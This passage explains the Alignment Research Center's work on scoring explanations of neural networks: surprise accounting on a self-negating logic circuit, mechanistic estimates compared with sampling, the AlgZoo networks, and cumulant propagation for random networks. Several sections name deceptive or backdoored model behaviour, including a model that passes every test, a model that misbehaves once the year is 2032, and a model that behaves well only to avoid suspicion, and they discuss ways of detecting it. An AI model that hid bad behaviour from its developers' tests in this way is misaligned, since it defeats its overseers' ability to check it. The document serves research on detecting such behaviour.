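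The pattern of NOT gates therefore hardly improves the score by itself. It saves 0.059 bits on each of the 256 settings, or 15.08 bits in total, but takes 15 bits to specify.

The last pattern is that the bottom half has an OR wherever the top half has an AND, and vice versa. Specifying this takes 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. The correlation now stays at −1 through every layer, because corresponding gates are never of the same type. This is an application of De Morgan's laws, under which the negation of "$x$ and $y$" is "not $x$ or not $y$". The bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE and the final OR always outputs TRUE.

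The pattern of AND and OR gates is useless without the pattern of NOT gates. If the NOTs on the two wires into the final gate were random, they would hide any relationship between the halves. Adding the AND and OR pattern directly to the final OR gate would raise the total from 107.25 to 114.25 bits. A search that considers one pattern at a time, and keeps it only if the total falls, would therefore discard the AND and OR pattern if it came first. The search would keep the pattern of NOT gates, which lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit.

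The first two partial explanations only make TRUE more likely, but the 23-bit explanation amounts to a proof. The best explanation of a behavior does not have to be a proof. For example, a cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that the output looks random, and we would not expect any explanation to do better than treating the output as random.

### Lookup tables and when to stop

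Under surprise accounting, a full trace of the computation is no better than no explanation. If someone runs the circuit on all 256 settings and presents the results as the explanation, that list has 256 bits of surprise, because each result could have been FALSE. A list of outputs was also no better than no explanation in a two-part code.

A lookup table is good enough if no other explanation has a lower total surprise. Suppose a network has memorized the answers to 60 unrelated yes-or-no questions. A table of the answers has a total surprise of 60 bits, and there may be no better explanation. If the network instead derives the answers from a rule, an explanation of how it does so may have a much lower total surprise, in which case the table is no longer good enough.

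We also need a way to tell whether a better explanation exists. Hilton suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimization that produced the behavior. Choosing one candidate out of 1,024 takes 10 bits of optimization, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. If the total surprise matches the bits of optimization, we have no reason to expect a better explanation.

Hilton could make this comparison because he built the circuit. He chose the gates of the top half at random, copied them in negated form to make the bottom half, and joined the halves with an OR. With two options for each of the 15 gates and 30 wires, there are $2^{45}$ circuits of this shape. The patterns in the 23-bit explanation leave the 7 gates and 15 wires of one half free, so $2^{22}$ of these circuits fit the patterns. That is one circuit in $2^{23}$, or about 8 million, so selecting one takes 23 bits of optimization,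 the same as the total surprise. Hilton concludes that no further structure remains, unless the construction was accidentally redundant or a pattern arose by chance.

The relevant amount is the optimization that went into this particular circuit, which may be more than the behavior requires. For example, a circuit always outputs TRUE if one of its inputs passes through only OR gates in the top half and the negation of that input passes through only OR gates in the bottom half. This pattern fixes only 7 gates and 8 wires, so it takes 15 bits to specify. But that explanation would be false for Hilton's circuit, in which corresponding gates are never both ORs.

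Nobody knows exactly how many bits of optimization training applied to a trained network. ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026), a collection of small networks for testing explanations, uses the number of bits needed to store the weights as an upper limit. If the weights of the network that memorized the answers take up 80 bits, a 60-bit table is within the limit. If it had learned 100 answers in the same 80 bits, a table would take 100 bits, more than training could have put into the weights, so there should be a better explanation. ARC says it has a "full understanding" of a network when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimization, which it counted as about 40 for a network with ten weights.

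Wu uses a similar comparison to decide whether a behavior needs explaining. For example, the first 100,000 digits of π contain more odd digits than even ones. A random sequence would do so about half the time, so this fact has only about 1 bit of surprise, and no explanation could reduce the surprise by more than that. For a network, Wu imagines one random function for every possible network of the same size. If even the best of these functions would be very unlikely to perform as well as the network, the network's performance needs an explanation.

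The rule also depends on the assumption that such explanations exist. ARC calls this the no-coincidence principle, after mathematician Timothy Gowers's remark that outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. The principle is a conjecture, and even if it is true, the explanations may be hard to find.

### The difference from minimum description length

One reader asked Hilton how surprise accounting differs from the minimum description length principle, which also adds the bits needed to describe an explanation to the bits needed to describe what it leaves out. Hilton replied that they share a basic idea but apply it to different problems. Minimum description length selects a model for a set of data. In this example, the data would presumably be the 256 settings, each paired with the output TRUE. The best model would then be a circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs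 TRUE, or "$x_1$ or not $x_1$" if the circuit must be built from gates.

Such a model takes only a few bits and needs no corrections, so it is much shorter than the 23-bit explanation. But it explains nothing about the original circuit. In surprise accounting, the circuit is given, and the explanation must show why those particular gates produce TRUE every time. "Always TRUE" only restates the behavior, and checking it one setting at a time takes 256 bits. The two approaches are closer when researchers also require a description to reproduce what each part of the network computes, as Gauderis and colleagues do.

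Explaining the given circuit matters most when nobody can check every input. Suppose sampling shows only that the circuit outputs TRUE on at least 99% of settings. Hilton thinks the 23-bit explanation would probably still be the best one, and it would show that the circuit outputs TRUE on all of them. Similarly, developers might observe that a model almost never does something harmful in a million tests. They could look for the best explanation of these results, then use it to estimate how likely the harmful behavior is on untested inputs. A model selected only to fit the test results would give them no reason to expect the same behavior elsewhere.

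### Choosing a reference class

Noticing the final OR gate counts as exactly 1 bit of surprise because Hilton considered only AND and OR gates and treated them as equally likely. The reference class is the set of circuits that might have occurred, together with their probabilities. Hilton's reference class also gives every wire an even chance of carrying a NOT.

Other choices give different totals. If each gate could equally well have been any of four types, noticing the final OR would take 2 bits, as would noticing each of the seven pairs of gates, and the full explanation would take 2 + 15 + 14 = 31 bits. If instead engineers joined a circuit to its own negation so often that one circuit in 16 had this form, noticing the form would take only 4 bits. The circuit and the structure being noticed are the same in each case.

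The bits of optimization depend on the reference class too, since they measure how rare the chosen circuit is among the alternatives. Using the same class for both sides of the comparison keeps them consistent but doesn't show that the class was a good choice. Choosing a class is harder for trained networks. Any structure that training normally produces will look surprising if the class consists of networks with random weights, but much of it will seem ordinary and take few bits to describe if the class consists of networks trained on similar tasks.

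Hilton accepts that the choice is arbitrary and considers this an obstacle to making heuristic explanations or surprise accounting precise. ARC would like to allow explanations that use several reference classes, and perhaps subjective ones that don't correspond to any exact set of probabilities. In 2024, Hilton said that ARC was preparing a paper on the subject but had not resolved the core issue.

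### Three ways to measure the explanation's surprise

Even with a fixed reference class, researchers have interpreted the surprise of an explanation in at least three ways: as its description length, as the information it adds to the reference class, or as the amount of computation needed to use it.

In the circuit, description length and information gain agree. For one pair of corresponding gates, each either AND or OR, a description needs one bit to record whether they are the same or different. Before the pattern is known, the four possible combinations are equally likely, each with a probability of 1/4. Knowing that the gates differ leaves only AND–OR and OR–AND, each with a probability of 1/2. This doubles the probability of the actual combination, which is an information gain of one bit.

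They can differ when an explanation also has to specify which component it describes. The reader who asked about the OR gate pointed out that identifying one gate out of 15 takes an extra 3.9 bits. Information gain doesn't count these bits because they concern only how we write the explanation down.

Description length also depends on how much is built into the method that turns an explanation into an estimate. Suppose an explanation uses one bit for each pair of wires in a circuit to record whether their values are correlated. For 100 wires, this takes 4,950 bits. If the method has an option to track every pair, the explanation needs only one bit to switch it on. In an extreme case, the option could run the circuit on every input. The explanation would then be 1 bit long and leave no surprise, for a total of 1 bit, but it wouldn't show why the circuit outputs TRUE.

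Measuring computation would expose this trick, because running the circuit 256 times takes far more computation than checking 23 features. It would also count the arithmetic that follows from an observation, such as tracking the correlation from −1 to −0.125. The 15 bits for the NOT gates leave that arithmetic out. But computation is measured in operations, and without a way to convert operations to bits, we couldn't add the formula's two terms, a problem that compact proofs also have.

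### Numerical outputs

Hilton's example has 256 possible inputs, and its output is either TRUE or FALSE. Most neural networks have continuous inputs and outputs, and there is no agreed way to calculate the surprise of their behavior.

Suppose an explanation predicts that a network's average output is 0.90, and the true average is 0.903. We can't calculate how surprising the true average is unless the explanation also gives probabilities for values near 0.90. We also have to decide how precisely to record the average, because each additional decimal place multiplies the number of possible values by ten and adds about 3.3 bits of surprise.

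Another problem is deciding how many inputs to count. Counting all 256 possible inputs is natural for the circuit, but a network with continuous inputs has infinitely many. The pattern of NOT gates adds 15 bits to the total once and saves 0.059 bits per input, so it is worth including by itself only if we count at least 255 inputs. It would raise the total by about 7 bits with 128 inputs and lower it by 574 bits with 10,000.

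This matters for the explanation-based criterion of knowledge because what a model knows could then depend on how many predictions someone chooses to count. A fact that helps a little on every prediction would become knowledge once the sample was large enough, even if the model had not changed.

### Attempts at a more precise version

ARC originally planned to automate the search for explanations. Researchers would set up a general explanation with adjustable parameters, then use gradient descent to find the settings with the lowest total surprise. ARC expected to do this while the network trained, so that the explanation could account for how training had shaped the network, including any hidden backdoors.

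*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) describes an activation model as one form such an explanation could take. The model assigns probabilities to the activations in each layer of a network. Training would probably reward the model for the quality of its explanation and for consistency between its probabilities for one layer and those for the next. The paper leaves open how to measure the explanation's quality, which surprise accounting was supposed to do.

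Activation models that treat one layer at a time can also lose structure they need to predict the network's output. Suppose the first layer of a network passes on a number and a scrambled copy of it. The second layer scrambles the number again and outputs 1 if the result matches the copy. The network always outputs 1, but an activation model that can't represent the scrambling treats the copy as random and predicts 1 only half of the time. A model of both layers together could record that they use the same scrambling, but how to derive it from the weights is less clear.

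*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by ARC researcher Mike Winer, describes a more recent attempt based on compression. The current best guess uses Kolmogorov complexity: any strange property of a network should reduce the length of the shortest program that produces the network. For example, listing the circuit's 15 gates and 30 wires takes 45 bits, but someone who knows the patterns needs only 22 bits, plus a short instruction for constructing the other half. The patterns save 23 bits, the same number that Hilton's accounting assigns to them.

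Kolmogorov complexity alone doesn't separate structure from randomness, because even the shortest program for a random string is very long, though the string has no structure to explain. Sophistication, a related measure, counts only the part of the description that captures structure. It is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies a set of which the object is a typical member. For the circuit, this set consists of all circuits that join a half to its own negation. A short program specifies this set, and the 22 bits that single out one member are random.

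Both measures ignore how long a program takes to run. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play board games without training data, so a short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed could reproduce its weights. But running that program would repeat the entire training. A useful explanation might therefore need a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. The ARC overview calls many of these ideas half-baked and says ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. It adds that continued failure to find good toy examples would be a "huge red flag".

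ARC has turned to a standard that doesn't require counting bits of surprise. *Competing with sampling* (2025) limits an explanation's length to roughly the size of the network and judges it by how accurate an estimate it gives for a fixed amount of computation. An explanation could score well by simply stating the network's average output, so ARC requires the same explanation to also give accurate estimates for randomly chosen questions about the network. As of January 2026, ARC still used surprise accounting to define full understanding but was focusing more on the accuracy of its estimates.

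## Predicting a network's average output without sampling

ARC's newer standard compares explanations with sampling, which runs a network on random inputs and averages the outputs. An explanation is good if it lets an algorithm estimate the average output at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation.

### Error against compute

Mean squared error is the average of the squared difference between an estimate and the true value. For sampling, it equals the variance of the network's output divided by the number of samples $N$:

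$$\text{mean squared error} = \frac{\text{Var}}{N}$$

Suppose a network answers 95.3% of inputs correctly, and we estimate that accuracy from random samples. If we score each answer 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, the variance is 0.953 × 0.047, or about 0.045. With 100 samples, the mean squared error of the estimate is 0.00045, and the typical error is its square root, 2.1 percentage points. With 10,000 samples, the typical error is 0.21 points, so a hundred times as much computation makes the estimate only ten times as accurate.

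Sampling works worst for rare events. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a million samples will almost certainly not include an example. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests before then would miss the failure, which could become common once the inputs change.

Knowing a network's structure can greatly reduce the computation needed for such estimates. ARC imagines a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating its probability by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs. Someone who could tell from the network's structure that the conditions are independent could estimate each condition's probability separately and multiply the results, using about 3 million runs in total.

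### Mechanistic estimates

ARC wants algorithms to deduce their estimates from a network's weights and structure, and it calls such estimates mechanistic. According to Mike Winer of ARC, a mechanistic method never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones. It also can't assume that two neurons are correlated in general just because they are correlated on 100 samples.

Consider the logic circuit from the previous section. Before anyone notices a pattern in its gates, the best estimate is that it outputs TRUE on half of its 256 settings. If we run it on ten settings and get TRUE each time, a sampling estimate would be 100%. For a mechanistic estimate, we count those ten settings as TRUE and leave the other 246 at 50%, which gives a total of 52%. This estimate reaches 100% only when the explanation includes the patterns of NOT, AND and OR gates. We can still choose the ten settings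 at random, as long as we don't treat them as representative.

ARC uses this rule because training optimizes a model's weights to make its behavior look good to the developers, and a deceptive model could behave well on every input they test. The rule seems needlessly strict for a circuit, since ten TRUE results in a row are good evidence that the circuit favors TRUE.

### The matching sampling principle

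The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always keep up with sampling. It says that every network architecture $M$ has an estimator $\mathbb{G}_M$, and that every setting $\theta$ of the weights has an explanation $\pi$ that is at most a constant factor longer than $\theta$. For every tolerance $\varepsilon$, the estimator takes at most about as long as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, and its error satisfies

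$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}_M(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the estimator may take as long as 10,000 runs of the network. Its mean squared error must be at most one ten-thousandth of the variance, which is the error expected from averaging 10,000 samples.

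The network's input has two parts, $c$ and $x$. For example, $M_\theta$ might play out a chess game between two programs, where $c$ is the starting position and $x$ is the random numbers the programs use. The average output over $x$ would then be one program's chance of winning from that position. The same explanation has to work for randomly chosen positions, so it can't just be the answer for one position.

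Sampling meets the conjecture's limits on time and error without any explanation of the network. The conjecture therefore depends on its final condition, that the estimator be mechanistic, but ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic." Winer warns that his own account will not give readers a complete sense of the term.

The conjecture builds on the no-coincidence principle, the idea that if an error is too large to be chance, its cause can be given in an explanation. Suppose a network takes 100 bits as input and outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, where a crude estimate predicts 50%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. But the output might depend only on the first ten bits, and happen to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only has to include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, because the estimator can run the network once for each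 combination and get the exact answer.

The example also shows why ARC talks about matching sampling rather than beating it. With time for only 512 runs, the estimator checks half of the combinations and assumes 50% for the rest, which leaves a typical error of 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points for sampling with the same number of runs. When much of a network's behavior is effectively random, using its structure gives only a modest advantage. ARC expects a much larger advantage for trained networks, which have more structure.

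An explanation is useful only if someone can find it. ARC therefore has a "train and explain" version of the conjecture, in which a second algorithm tracks the training and builds the explanation along the way, taking at most a constant multiple of the training time.

Unlike a compact proof, the estimator doesn't have to verify the explanation, so a false explanation can lead to a false estimate. ARC accepts this because the "train and explain" version is already meant to give accurate estimates on average over the random choices made in training. Verification could also slow the estimator down by a factor of the network's size, which ARC doesn't consider feasible.

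These explanations are meant for algorithms and may be as hard for people to read as the network itself. Asked about chess programs, Christiano replied in the comments on *Returning to ARC* that an explanation would not teach anyone the rules of chess, but that if a program sometimes decided not to play well, its estimated chance of winning should fall in those games.

### AlgZoo

AlgZoo, ARC's collection from January 2026, contains networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on tasks that large language models do easily. ARC has worked longest on the networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

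These networks read the list one number at a time and use the same weights at every step:

$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{hh} h_t + W^{hi} x_t\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the new number, $h_t$ holds the activations from the step before, and $W^{hh}$ and $W^{hi}$ are weights. After the last step, a third set of weights turns the activations into one score for each position, and the network's answer is the position with the highest score. The inputs are random numbers from a standard normal distribution.

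| Neurons | Numbers in the list | Weights | Accuracy | Best mechanistic estimate by ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Far cheaper than sampling |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | None that competes with sampling |

In a list of two, the second-largest number is the smaller one. ARC built a perfect version of the smallest network by hand, using only the weights 1 and −1. After the last step, one neuron holds the second number minus the first, or zero if that difference is negative. The other neuron holds the reverse difference, or zero if it is negative. For the list 5, 3, they hold 0 and 2, and the network correctly picks the second position.

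The trained network works in nearly the same way, but its weights don't balance exactly. The difference between its two scores is $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, with coefficients that depend on which of six regions the pair of numbers falls in. In four regions, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to prove that every answer is right. In the other two, perfect accuracy would require equal coefficients, but they differ by about one part in 2,048. The network therefore makes mistakes only when the two numbers are almost the same. The predicted error rate is about 1 in $2\pi \times 2{,}048$ inputs, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate.

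This calculation takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate. In surprise accounting, checking the signs of the ten weights and the sizes of four of them adds 14 bits, and comparing the coefficients in four regions adds 4. Finding that two pairs of coefficients agree to one part in 2,048 adds 11 bits for each pair. Almost no surprise remains in the accuracy, so the total is about 40 bits. That plausibly matches the amount of optimization done in training, so ARC considers the network fully understood.

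Going through regions one at a time soon becomes impractical because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. For the network with 32 weights, ARC used approximate symmetries to handle similar regions together. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network too, but is less sure.

The network with 432 weights has too many regions for this approach, so ARC looked for neurons with a recognizable role. Two of them, neurons 2 and 4, keep track of the largest number so far, which always equals the sum of their values. At each step, neuron 2 takes on the sum of both neurons' previous values, and neuron 4 takes on the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't. For the list 3, 9, 7, their values are 0 and 3, then 3 and 6, then 9 and 0.

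Three more neurons build on these two. Neuron 6, for example, computes the largest number so far with one recent number left out. Leaving one out is useful because the maximum of 3, 9 and 7 changes only if we leave out the 9, and it then drops to 7, the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate.

But the hand-built network doesn't explain the trained one. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC hasn't matched them to anything in the hand-built version. It also hasn't worked out how the approximations for the first five neurons affect the result. ARC's measure can't be applied yet, because nobody has turned the description into an estimate of the network's accuracy. A study of circuits might still present the five neurons as a partial explanation and give it a score.

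ARC challenged other researchers to match sampling on this network. Since an estimate for one network could be right by luck, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many altered copies.

Several readers attempted the challenge. One found that four neurons closely follow a formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another worked out which neurons are active at each step after a large number, which reduces the remaining steps to multiplication by a single matrix. Someone replied to ask this second reader to turn the analysis into an estimate of the accuracy, and pointed out that the correlations would have to come from the weights rather than from observed activations.

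A third attempt, ATLAS, appears in the comments under *Returning to ARC*. An AI-written summary of the project gives the network's accuracy, supposedly read from the weights, as 0.953019. This matches the sampled accuracy to all six decimal places, which is a reason for doubt because sampling is that precise only after tens of billions of runs. ATLAS may instead have sorted the errors from one set of samples into categories, which would reproduce the sampled accuracy without predicting it. The code is private, and the summary doesn't give how much computation the method uses, so readers can't compare it with sampling. In the same thread, Christiano wrote that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone" for ARC.

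### What an explanation can leave unexplained

AlgZoo's inputs are random numbers, but large models learn from text and images, and analyzing a model's weights can't explain why the world produced that data. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, considered this the most likely point of failure in ARC's plan. He explained why later that year in a series of posts that ARC lists on its blog.

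A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words usually appeared together in its training data. The reasons for that lie in American politics, so an explanation of the model has to accept the pattern as a brute fact. But someone could just as well accept as a brute fact that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to. The explanation would then miss the possibility that the model behaves well only to avoid suspicion. The explanation-based criterion of knowledge would also miss any reasons behind a fact accepted this way.

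ARC's plan at the time didn't distinguish between the two cases. ARC hoped to score how important each regularity was and have an automated search explain the most important ones first, within a fixed amount of computation. Matolcsi objected that nobody knew how to divide the computation among them. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. By most standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. The search might therefore use up its computation rediscovering Newton's physics and never reach the deception. ARC could limit the search to what the model itself has learned, but Matolcsi doubted that this idea made sense for a neural network.

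One reader replied that training already solves a similar problem. Gradient descent memorizes some facts and finds general rules for others, without anyone specifying which facts to memorize. A search for explanations might do the same. The response was that training only has to improve a model's predictions. The search would also have to explain the model's deception reliably, even if that didn't help explain its performance or simplify the explanation.

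Christiano, who had returned to lead ARC, told Matolcsi in 2026 that the plan had changed. ARC no longer accepts brute facts about pure computation. It was once willing to treat "a queen is worth nine pawns" as a brute fact, but the value of a queen follows from the rules of chess and the programs that play it. ARC now wants to deduce how much losing a queen reduces a given program's chance of winning, and to do so more accurately than it could by playing out games.

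Christiano argued that this removes the need to divide effort among regularities. A single explanation, about as long as the network's weights, would cover all the structure that training creates. It wouldn't have to list the endless unstructured details of the network's behavior, because the estimator would compute more of them the longer it ran, just as it checks the 1,024 combinations in the earlier example.

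On this view, only the data can contain brute facts. Christiano would learn these facts from examples, as machine learning systems do, giving priority to simple ones, and then deduce the model's behavior from them. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" accounts for a tiny part of a model's weights, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so there would be no reason to adopt it. Winer adds that learning about the data from samples is safe in a way that learning about the model is not. Nobody can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for homework help, but no training process has shaped that number in a way that could mislead us.

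Part of Matolcsi's objection still stands, because someone has to decide which facts about the data to learn. Christiano proposes learning whatever is needed to predict the model's loss, which should include everything the model could have learned. He admits that ARC has given this question less attention than the others. One ARC researcher had already conceded to Matolcsi that no realistic use of the method could avoid the question, since any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data.

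Christiano also accepts that the new plan is more ambitious and moves the difficulty to an earlier stage. But the plan makes failure easier to recognize. If ARC can't explain networks in purely computational settings, it can't attribute the failure to brute facts. ARC hasn't explained the AlgZoo network with 432 weights, which is in such a setting.

### Networks with random weights

ARC's strongest result so far is for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are ordinary layered networks, with random weights. Their algorithm estimates a particular network's average output on normally distributed inputs from its weights, without running the network.

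The method is called cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that summarize a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure departures from a bell curve, such as lopsidedness. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs, uses them to calculate those of the first layer, and continues layer by layer to the output.

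Suppose the weighted sum entering a neuron has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the neuron replaces negative values with zero. An algorithm that tracks only the average predicts an average output of 0. If it also tracks the variance and assumes a bell curve, it predicts $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40. Third-order cumulants correct this figure if the distribution is lopsided.

Tracking cumulants up to order $K$ makes the mean squared error shrink in proportion to $1/n^K$, where $n$ is the number of neurons in each layer. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small target error, their best algorithm needs less computation than sampling, by a factor proportional to $n$. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments mostly used ReLU.

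The experiments used networks with up to 256 neurons per layer. At this width, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight hidden layers, they were less efficient than sampling when they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because ARC didn't try to optimize the code.

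The new method's advantage over sampling was greater for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a neuron's value exceeds 3, with a budget equivalent to 5,695 samples. With that many samples, sampling does worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than about 1 in 5,695. The new method's relative error was under 30% for events with a probability of around 1 in 570,000.

In another test, Wu and colleagues trained a small network to imitate a larger random one by lowering a mechanistic estimate of the loss, without sampling any inputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a longer-term hope of training models this way. Ordinary training can't teach a model to avoid a disaster that never occurs in the samples, but a mechanistic estimate could include the disaster's probability.

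None of these estimates uses an explanation. Networks with random weights have no learned structure to explain, so $\pi$ can be empty. The result supports the claim that deduction can compete with sampling, but it doesn't test whether anyone can find explanations of trained networks.

### Deeper networks

When ARC announced a public contest in June 2026 to improve on its methods, it acknowledged that they "break down as the depth grows," even for random networks. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

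The first main phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. According to *A technique census of Phase 1* (August 2026), a participant's review of the published entries, the gain from third-order cumulants fell from a factor of 46 at four layers to 1.3 at 32, and the best published entries used improved forms of sampling. Some replaced random inputs with 66,048 evenly spread ones. Analysis of the weights helped most as a guide to sampling. The most accurate published entry quickly calculated from the weights which neurons are almost always on or almost always off, and concentrated its samples on the rest.

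This is only weak evidence against ARC's expectation, because nobody outside the leading teams knows whether their methods were mechanistic. Those teams published nothing, and their mean squared errors were around a hundred times smaller than those of the best published entry.

The contest's second phase, which closed to submissions on October 17, 2026, used networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. These networks should suit ARC's methods better than those in the first phase, because Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on the number of layers divided by the width. That ratio was 1/8 in the first phase and 1/64 in the second. The four-layer networks on which ARC had beaten sampling also had a ratio of 1/64.

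### The distance to large models

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because low-order cumulants capture most of what matters. Trained networks are harder because a few specific high-order cumulants may matter a great deal. ARC suspects that an explanation could identify which of these the algorithm should track, with a small update after each training step. It compares the plan to a proof by induction, in which random networks are the base case and the update is the inductive step. ARC doesn't yet have the inductive step, but in 2025 it reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained.

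The largest trained network on which ARC has reported matching sampling has 32 weights, and ARC's researchers did much of the analysis by hand. GPT-3 has more than five billion times as many weights and learned from real text. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks it very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist, but less than 50% likely that finding them is not much harder than training the networks. He also sees a significant chance that, if ARC is going to fail, it will find out within 6 to 12 months.

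## One example scored by every measure

The logic circuit that always outputs TRUE is small enough to score on every measure. Its top half computes some function of the eight inputs, its bottom half computes the opposite, and a final OR gate combines the two. The behavior to explain is that the output is TRUE on all 256 input settings. We can define the loss as the share of settings on which the output is FALSE, so the circuit has a loss of 0 and a coin flip would have a loss of 0.5.

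The table compares five explanations. The bit counts for total surprise follow the Alignment Research Center's accounting, and the rest of the table is an illustration, not a published result. The loss-recovered scores apply to both resampling ablation and causal scrubbing and use a coin flip as the baseline.

| Explanation | Loss recovered | Description length of the outputs (bits) | Total surprise (bits) | Estimated share of TRUE | Proved share of TRUE |
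|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% by definition, 100% if tested | 256 | 256 | 50% | 0% |
| The last gate is an OR | 50.1% to 99.2% | 107.25 | 107.25 | 75% | 0% |
| One half is the negation of the other, and the last gate is an OR | 100% | 23 | 23 | 100% | 100% |
| Lookup table of all 256 outputs | 100% | 256 | 256 | 100% | 100% |
| The output is constant | 100% | A few | 256 | 100%, but only asserted | 0% |

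### Splitting the two halves

Someone who points out only the final OR gate makes no claim about how the two halves are related. To test this explanation, we run the top half on one random setting and the bottom half on another. Let $p$ be the share of settings on which the top half is TRUE. The bottom half is then FALSE on the same share of settings. The output is FALSE only if both halves are, which happens with probability $(1-p)\,p$, so

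$$P(\text{TRUE}) = 1 - p(1-p) \ge 0.75$$

because $p(1-p)$ is never more than 1/4. Against a coin flip, the explanation recovers

$$\frac{p(1-p) - 0.5}{0 - 0.5} = 1 - 2p(1-p) \ge 50\%$$

The exact score depends on gates that the explanation doesn't mention. If the top half has only AND gates, with no NOTs, it is TRUE on one setting in 256, and the explanation recovers 99.2% of the loss. The lowest possible score for a circuit of this shape is 50.1%. One way to get it is a top half that is TRUE when at least one of the first two inputs is on, at least one of the next two, and at least one of the last four, which happens on 135 of the 256 settings. The explanation is equally good for both circuits, and its total surprise is 107.25 bits for each. It scores higher on the first because the bottom half is nearly always TRUE by itself, so splitting the halves does little damage.

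The score also depends on using a separate random input for each half. Causal scrubbing normally uses one random input for all omitted nodes that feed into the same node. Both halves would then come from the same run, so their values would always be opposite and the score would rise to 100%, even though nobody had noticed the negation. To get the lower score, researchers have to list the halves as separate nodes in the hypothesis.

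Shuffling the labels doesn't work as a baseline here, because every label is TRUE and shuffling changes nothing. The baseline loss and the circuit's own loss are both 0, so the formula for loss recovered gives 0/0.

The same problem is why having no explanation gets two different scores. The coin-flip baseline gives 0% to someone who can only guess. But to test the claim that no part of the circuit matters, we replace the whole run with a run on another setting, which also outputs TRUE, so the score is 100%. This would happen with any behavior that never varies, such as a model passing all its safety tests.

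### What each measure leaves uncharged

Loss recovered and causal scrubbing don't penalize length, so the lookup table scores 100%. The constant explanation also scores 100%. It implies that all settings are interchangeable, and replacing one with another leaves the output unchanged. The test correctly accepts this claim, but the claim contains no information about the gates.

Interchange interventions can separate the negation explanation from the table and the constant, which have no intermediate values to exchange. Suppose we copy the bottom half's value from a run on another setting into the original run. If the top half is FALSE in the original run and TRUE in the other, the negation explanation correctly predicts that the output will become FALSE.

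Description length penalizes long explanations, but when it covers only the outputs, it doesn't penalize missing structure. The constant therefore scores about 20 bits better than the negation explanation. The stricter version that Gauderis and colleagues use would reject the constant. They treat faithfulness and complexity as practical substitutes for the full description length, so anyone using their approach would still have to measure both.

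The negation explanation has much lower total surprise than the constant, because the constant only restates the behavior. But surprise accounting doesn't count computation. When ARC analyzed the AlgoZoo network with ten weights, it counted no surprise for rescaling the neurons or working out the general form of the output, because these steps didn't depend on the particular values of the weights. They were quick, but they would have added 0 bits even if they had taken a year of computer time.

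The standard for mechanistic estimates does take computation into account. Under ARC's matching sampling principle, the error may be at most a fraction of the output's variance. This circuit's output has zero variance, so a single random run gives the exact answer, and a mechanistic estimate must be exact too, in roughly the time it takes to evaluate 15 gates. The negation explanation needs 23 checks, which is close enough because the principle allows a constant factor. The lookup table needs 256 runs, or 3,840 gate evaluations. The estimate of 75% from the OR gate fails unless there is also time to run every setting.

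The constant explanation gives the exact average without any computation. ARC requires one explanation to answer many randomly chosen questions. The constant explanation meets this requirement if each question fixes some of the circuit's inputs and asks for the average output over the others, because the answer is always 100%. It would fail if the questions were about how often each inner gate outputs TRUE. We can calculate these frequencies exactly for the top half with one multiplication per gate, because each input is used only once there. The negation explanation then gives the frequency for each matching gate in the bottom half, which is 1 minus its partner's.

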